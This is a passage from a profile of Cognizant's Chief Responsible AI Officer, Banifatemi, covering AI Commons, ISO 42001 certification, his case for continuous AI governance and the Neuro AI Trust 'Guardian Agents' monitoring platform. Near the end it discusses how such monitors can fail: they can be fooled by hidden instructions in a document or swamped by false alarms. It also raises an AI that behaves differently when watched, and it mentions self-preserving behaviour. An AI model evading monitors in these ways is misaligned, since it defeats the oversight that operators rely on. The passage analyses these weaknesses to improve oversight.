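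A second framework came to AI Commons from the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Em Lenartowicz led a project on licences covering how companies deploy AI rather than what they train it on. According to CLEA's *AI Commons Commitments (AICC), a licence framework for AI deployments*, the project had produced a series of publications, a draft standard and an international working group by the time it moved to AI Commons in November 2026 under the name Deployment Commitments.

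Otherwise, AI Commons has mostly convened people. Of the first 22 entries in its timeline, 13 are events or series of events, three are publications and one is the early licence. The timeline is on a page called "Events", which naturally favours events, but the rest of the site gives a similar impression. AI Commons claims more than 45 partners across six continents, and its *People* page lists dozens of well-known names, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as "connected to" the group without giving their roles. Articles explaining AMPL and the restart were still marked "coming soon", and Banifatemi's AI Commons profile still describes the knowledge hub as something that "we are creating".

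Russell warned at the first summit that many successful uses of AI "evaporate" because no organisation maintains them. AI Commons has lasted ten years but has yet to show a tool that many people rely on.

The ITU took up the data commons idea through its Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons. Project Resilience, a related effort, involves the ITU and Cognizant. AI Commons describes a workshop, planned alongside the AI for Good summit, on building a shared "decision-augmentation platform" for global problems. Such software helps people compare policies but leaves the choice to them. The proposed platform resembles the second phase of the Pandemic Response Challenge.

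A 2024 speaker page for the Science Summit lists him as co-founder and director of AI Commons, but the group's own site lists him without a title.

### GPAI, the OECD and the Presidio Recommendations

Banifatemi's policy work has mostly been in expert groups, which advise governments but cannot make rules. According to Leonardo/ISAST, he was elected to the expert group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, and co-chairs its working group on responsible AI. AI Commons dates its own work with GPAI, under the heading "Scaling Responsible AI", to 2022–2024. GPAI has since combined with the OECD's work on AI, so the co-chair post may no longer exist in that form.

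His role at the OECD is a little unclear. The OECD lists him in its futures and investment groups without listing a leadership position for him in either. His biography on the ITU's site describes him as co-leader of groups on the future of AI, investment and trustworthiness, but it doesn't name the organisation behind each one.

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, AI Commons and the World Economic Forum held a summit in San Francisco on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The Forum published the resulting *Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* that year. The 30 recommendations cover development and release, international collaboration and social progress. For example, they advise developers to have diverse "red teams" attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. These practices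 are sensible, but the recommendations are voluntary, and a company could endorse them all without changing much.

AI Commons also contributed to the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI in September 2023, focusing on what developers owe in return for training their systems on humanity's "shared intellectual inheritance". This contribution was an early form of the argument in AI Commons' 2026 manifesto.

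Alongside this work, Banifatemi has taught as a guest lecturer and adjunct MBA professor. According to the OECD page, he has taught at UC Berkeley, UC Irvine, Chapman University, Claremont McKenna College and HEC Paris.

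## What does he do at Cognizant, and what does he argue about governing AI?

As Chief Responsible AI Officer, Banifatemi leads the governance of Cognizant's own AI and is a spokesman for some of the controls the company sells to clients. In this role, he mainly argues that AI systems change too often for occasional reviews to be enough, so organisations should monitor them continuously. Cognizant has sold software that does this since 2026.

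### The appointment and the job

Banifatemi probably joined Cognizant in the autumn of 2024, though the company doesn't seem to have announced it. That September, a Science Summit speaker page still described him as co-founder of AI Commons and a former XPRIZE lead, and didn't mention Cognizant. Speakers often reuse old biographies, so he may have started before then. He had his present title by 16 December, when Cognizant (2024) announced a certificate for its management of AI. He still held the post on 4 December 2026, when Cognizant's *A strategic imperative for enterprise AI*, its page on responsible AI, listed him and Babak Hodjat as leaders of that work.

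According to his World Economic Forum biography, his job is global and covers strategy and governance for the company's AI systems and platforms, including aligning them with international standards and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The stated aim is to enable large-scale adoption of AI while managing the risks. Those goals conflict when a profitable project is also risky, and his public biographies don't mention whether he can stop such a project or whom he reports to.

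Cognizant's *Our experts* lists Hodjat, the Chief AI Officer, with the executive leadership team and Banifatemi with the authors from industries and service lines. This is a small clue to Banifatemi's rank but weak evidence of how much influence he has, because the second group also includes the Chief Information Officer, Neal Ramasamy.

He works with a company framework called Cognizant Trust, which sets out steps for keeping an AI system transparent, fair, safe, accountable and reliable at each stage of its life. If Cognizant built a system to sort insurance claims, for example, fairness would require a test for bias before release, and accountability would require a way for customers to contest a decision. Cognizant also offers clients plans for responding to incidents and for retiring a system safely. It doesn't publish the pass marks for its tests, so outsiders can't tell how strict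 they are.

### What the ISO certificate covers

In December 2024, the certifier DNV certified Cognizant under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Cognizant said it was the first global IT services company to hold an accredited certificate. Auditors for this kind of standard read policies and risk assessments, interview staff and sample records to check who is responsible for each system, whether the company considers how each one could harm people, and whether managers fix the problems they find.

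Auditors don't normally test the models themselves. For the insurance system, they might ask who approved it and whether a bias test is on file, but they wouldn't submit thousands of claims to see how it behaves. A company can follow a sound process and still release a model that fails badly in some unusual case.

Barbara Frencia of DNV made the fairly careful claim that Cognizant had put "process governance" in place, and the certificate is decent evidence of that. Banifatemi went further and said the milestone reinforced the company's leadership "in building safe AI systems", which the certificate supports only weakly.

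The certification may also cover less of the company than the announcement implied. In 2024, Cognizant wrote that its approach helped apply the standards consistently across all client work and internal operations. On its current page, the company says the certification is for "key delivery centers and service lines". Limited certificates are normal, but a client should ask whether the certificate covers the team doing its work.

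Banifatemi can't take much of the credit if he joined that autumn. The company had involved its marketing, IT, legal, delivery and customer service teams, and most of that work was probably done before he arrived.

### Shared tests for AI

Banifatemi wrote his first long essay at Cognizant, *Building trustworthy AI together* (2025), after the July 2025 AI for Good summit in Geneva, where he had discussed AI testing with people from the OECD, Oxford and Berkeley. In it, he describes three problems he took from the event: many regions lack the tools to test AI safely, standards vary widely, and organisations treat testing as a milestone when it should be a continuous process.

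He argued that an AI system can be accurate on a test and then become unreliable as conditions change, so people should test it in the setting where they will use it and keep testing it afterwards. In his view, companies and countries that do this separately will get results nobody can compare, and the poorer ones may not be able to do it at all. He concluded that no single organisation or government can manage alone and that "we need a shared infrastructure".

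This is the reasoning behind AI Commons, applied to tests instead of data and computing power. It may work better for tests, because they are easy to copy and their results become more comparable as more people use them. But developers can train on a public test, which makes it easier to game, so somebody would have to keep some of the questions secret. He didn't propose who should do that or who should pay for it.

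His example of useful AI was an irrigation planner from Project Resilience, the platform involving Cognizant and the ITU. The planner uses a crop simulator to suggest when to water, and aims to raise yields with less water. He also repeated a statistic from the session that up to 40 percent of crops are lost before harvest and another 40 percent after it, leaving 20 percent for people to eat. If the second 40 percent is a share of what farmers harvest, 36 percent of the original crop is left. An irrigation planner can help only with the losses before harvest.

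### The case for continuous governance

Banifatemi made the argument more fully in January 2026, in an article for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. His co-author, Karla Yee Amezaga, leads the Forum's initiatives on AI and data governance. *Agile AI governance* begins with the claim that generative AI and AI agents no longer behave like tools with a fixed function, because they respond to users, take in new information and interact with other systems. The most serious operational risks therefore appear after release, when a periodic audit may be months away.

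Suppose an insurer audits its claims system every January, and the supplier updates the underlying model in March. If the new version is harsher on one group of customers and the system handles 10,000 claims a month, it could process about 100,000 before the next audit. A monitor that compared results each day might detect the change within a week.

They therefore propose three changes. Companies should monitor AI systems continuously, using automated attacks to find weaknesses and alarms to flag unusual behaviour. Safeguards should adapt, for example by restricting what a system can access once a measure of risk passes a set threshold. Governments and companies should share oversight through national evaluation centres, common testing methods and incident reports. They want "safe-harbour" rules to protect companies that report problems early from punishment.

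The first step of the argument is a little overstated, because most deployed language models don't learn from each conversation. Their parameters stay fixed until the developer releases an update. The conclusion still holds, since a system's behaviour can change when somebody updates the model, rewrites its instructions, connects a new tool or gives it different data. But the company controls some of these changes, and retesting after every change would catch many problems without constant monitoring.

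Their evidence is thin in places. They write that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer delays and expand high-risk uses faster, but give no figures. They also cite AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, as a sign that continuous assessment is feasible for a whole country. But they describe it as putting tests into "structured evaluation cycles", which sounds more like frequent periodic testing.

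### Responsible AI as a product

Cognizant began selling much of this within six months. In May, Cognizant (2026) launched Secure AI Services, promising "provable trust" by securing models and data before release and monitoring how the AI behaves in use. The service combines the Trust framework, a secure process for developing AI agents, and a cybersecurity platform. Cognizant mentioned work with more than 250 large companies, but that number covers digital transformation programmes in general, not buyers of the new service.

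In June, Cognizant (2026) announced that it had connected its monitoring platform, Neuro AI Trust, to ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, which shows a company all its AI systems and their permissions in one place. The companies want to move clients from "periodic compliance" to more continuous assurance, a goal the January article described in nearly the same words. Executives other than Banifatemi spoke for both launches.

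Banifatemi spoke for the full launch of Neuro AI Trust in July. According to Cognizant (2026), the platform's "Guardian Agents" watch a client's other AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software. The platform checks each interaction against the client's policies and allows it, gives a warning or blocks it. It can hold a risky or unclear decision until a person has reviewed it, and it keeps records so that an auditor can later replay what happened. It also has a kill switch. Cognizant offers the platform to banks, insurers, healthcare companies and several other industries, according to its product page, *Neuro AI Trust*.

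The guardians follow whole sequences of messages because some failures don't show up in any single message. For example, a refund agent might send a case to a fraud agent, which finds it unclear and sends it back. Each message complies with the rules, but the case keeps passing between them and the customer never gets an answer. Cognizant lists such loops among the problems the guardians can catch.

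Banifatemi said the company knew the platform was effective "because we have applied it to our own AI systems". It runs on Cognizant's intranet, which serves 350,000 employees, so this is a large trial. In March 2026, Cognizant's podcast *The Agent Effect* reported that the intranet's agents had halved support tickets and received 92 percent positive feedback, with more than 10 million interactions. That is good evidence that employees find the agents useful. At the launch, Cognizant did not give the figures needed to judge the guardians, such as how many harmful actions they caught, how many they missed and how often they blocked something harmless.

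It cited the research firm Gartner, which found that organisations with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times more likely to govern AI effectively. Companies that buy such platforms probably already care more about governance, so the platforms may account for only part of the difference.

In October, Cognizant (2026) expanded its governance offerings to include cost control by adding AI Nexus, which helps clients "govern the cost, quality and results of AI".

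### AI agents and employees

In Cognizant's *Beyond efficiency* (2025), Banifatemi wrote that automation will inevitably absorb some roles and that leaders lose trust if they deny it. He argued that they should retrain people where possible, move others to new work and give the rest a fair exit. In his 2017 article for the ITU, he had expected AI to free people for more creative work but didn't say what would happen to those who couldn't make the move.

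He argues that employers who cut staff save money quickly but become less able to cope when conditions change. He would rather they use AI for routine work and keep people for judgement. His examples are reasonable, such as shops that lost checkout jobs and gained jobs in digital merchandising. But he doesn't say how many jobs were lost or gained, so the shops may have cut far more jobs than they added.

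He also wants AI agents to act as "living archives" of what experienced staff know. This would help new employees, but it would also make experienced ones easier to replace, which he doesn't discuss.

Banifatemi wrote that the best people will expect AI that increases their impact and doesn't monitor their productivity. But when an employee uses an AI agent, a detailed record of what the agent did is partly a record of what the employee did. A company that uses Neuro AI Trust on its intranet would need firm limits on who can read those records, or it could end up using the tool to monitor its staff.

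### Does the argument for monitoring hold up?

If AI agents monitor other agents, somebody has to check the monitors too. A guardian that runs on the same model as the agent it watches may have the same blind spots, so a document with hidden instructions could fool both. False alarms are a more common problem. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and 100 are harmful. A guardian that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce about 10,100 alerts a day, fewer than one in a hundred of them real. Reviewing each alert for two minutes would take 42 people working full time, and they will soon stop reading carefully.

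Banifatemi's side can fairly reply that a monitor doesn't have to be perfect to be better than a yearly audit. A company can run the guardian on a different model, send people only the most serious alerts, and plant harmful actions to see how many it catches. Auditors can use the stored records to check its decisions. But there is no agreed standard for a good monitor. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has started an initiative on standards for AI agents, but its standards are voluntary.

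Smaller firms would find all this harder. Every check by a guardian uses computing power, and a firm with 50 employees can't put 42 people on alerts. Banifatemi raised a version of this problem in 2025, when he wrote that many regions lack testing tools. He and Yee Amezaga argue that rules should depend on risk. A small lender that uses AI to refuse loans needs a good deal of monitoring, while a bakery that uses it to write a newsletter needs hardly any. Shared tests would also lower the cost. That seems right, though the small lender would still pay more per loan than a large bank.

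Advertising a certificate while arguing that periodic compliance can't keep up is somewhat awkward, but certification and continuous monitoring can work together. ISO/IEC 42001 itself requires a company to monitor its AI management and keep improving it, so auditors can check that monitoring exists and use its results as evidence. A certificate is also harder for the company to adjust in its own favour, because an outsider decides whether to issue it. Neuro AI Trust, by contrast, enforces policies set by Cognizant's clients, so a client with lax policies will get a good report.

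The EU's AI Act already contains some of what Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga want, so it is less static than the article's contrast with "periodic compliance" suggests. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the Act requires automatic logs, human oversight, monitoring after a system goes on the market, and a new assessment after a substantial change. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict them and fine their providers. Those powers apply to the companies that make the models, but the banks and insurers that buy from Cognizant mostly use models made by others.

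It is less clear whether the law should change as often as Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga would like. Companies can't easily plan for requirements that keep changing, and the two also warn of a "compliance maze" for businesses in several countries. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying its digital rules, including the AI Act. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* argues that simplification should mean more precise rules, with clear responsibilities and consistent procedures. The best compromise is probably to keep the legal duties stable and update the tests and thresholds more often.

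Cognizant also has a commercial interest. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga used its Trust framework as an example of the monitoring they recommend. The Forum, of which Cognizant is a strategic partner, summarised their article as a case for monitoring "through AI governance platforms", and Cognizant launched one six months later. IT Brief New Zealand, a trade publication, described the launch as part of Cognizant's effort to supply AI platforms as well as connect other people's systems.

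His byline named his employer, and profiting from an argument doesn't make it wrong. In 2017, years before he joined Cognizant, he had also called for regulation that keeps pace with technology. EY, a rival consultancy, makes much the same case for real-time monitoring of AI agents, but its support is less persuasive because it sells advice on the subject. Independent tests of Neuro AI Trust would be more persuasive than either his earlier position or EY's support.

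Banifatemi has written very little about humans losing control of AI or about aligning very capable systems. The January article lists "self-preserving behaviour" among the things monitoring could detect, along with false statements and unfair results. In his 2025 essay, he asked how AI agents can "remain aligned with human values" as they become more powerful, but he didn't suggest a method. Continuous monitoring could help, especially if it can block an action before it happens. It would work less well against an AI that can recognise the monitor and behave differently when watched, a case he doesn't discuss.
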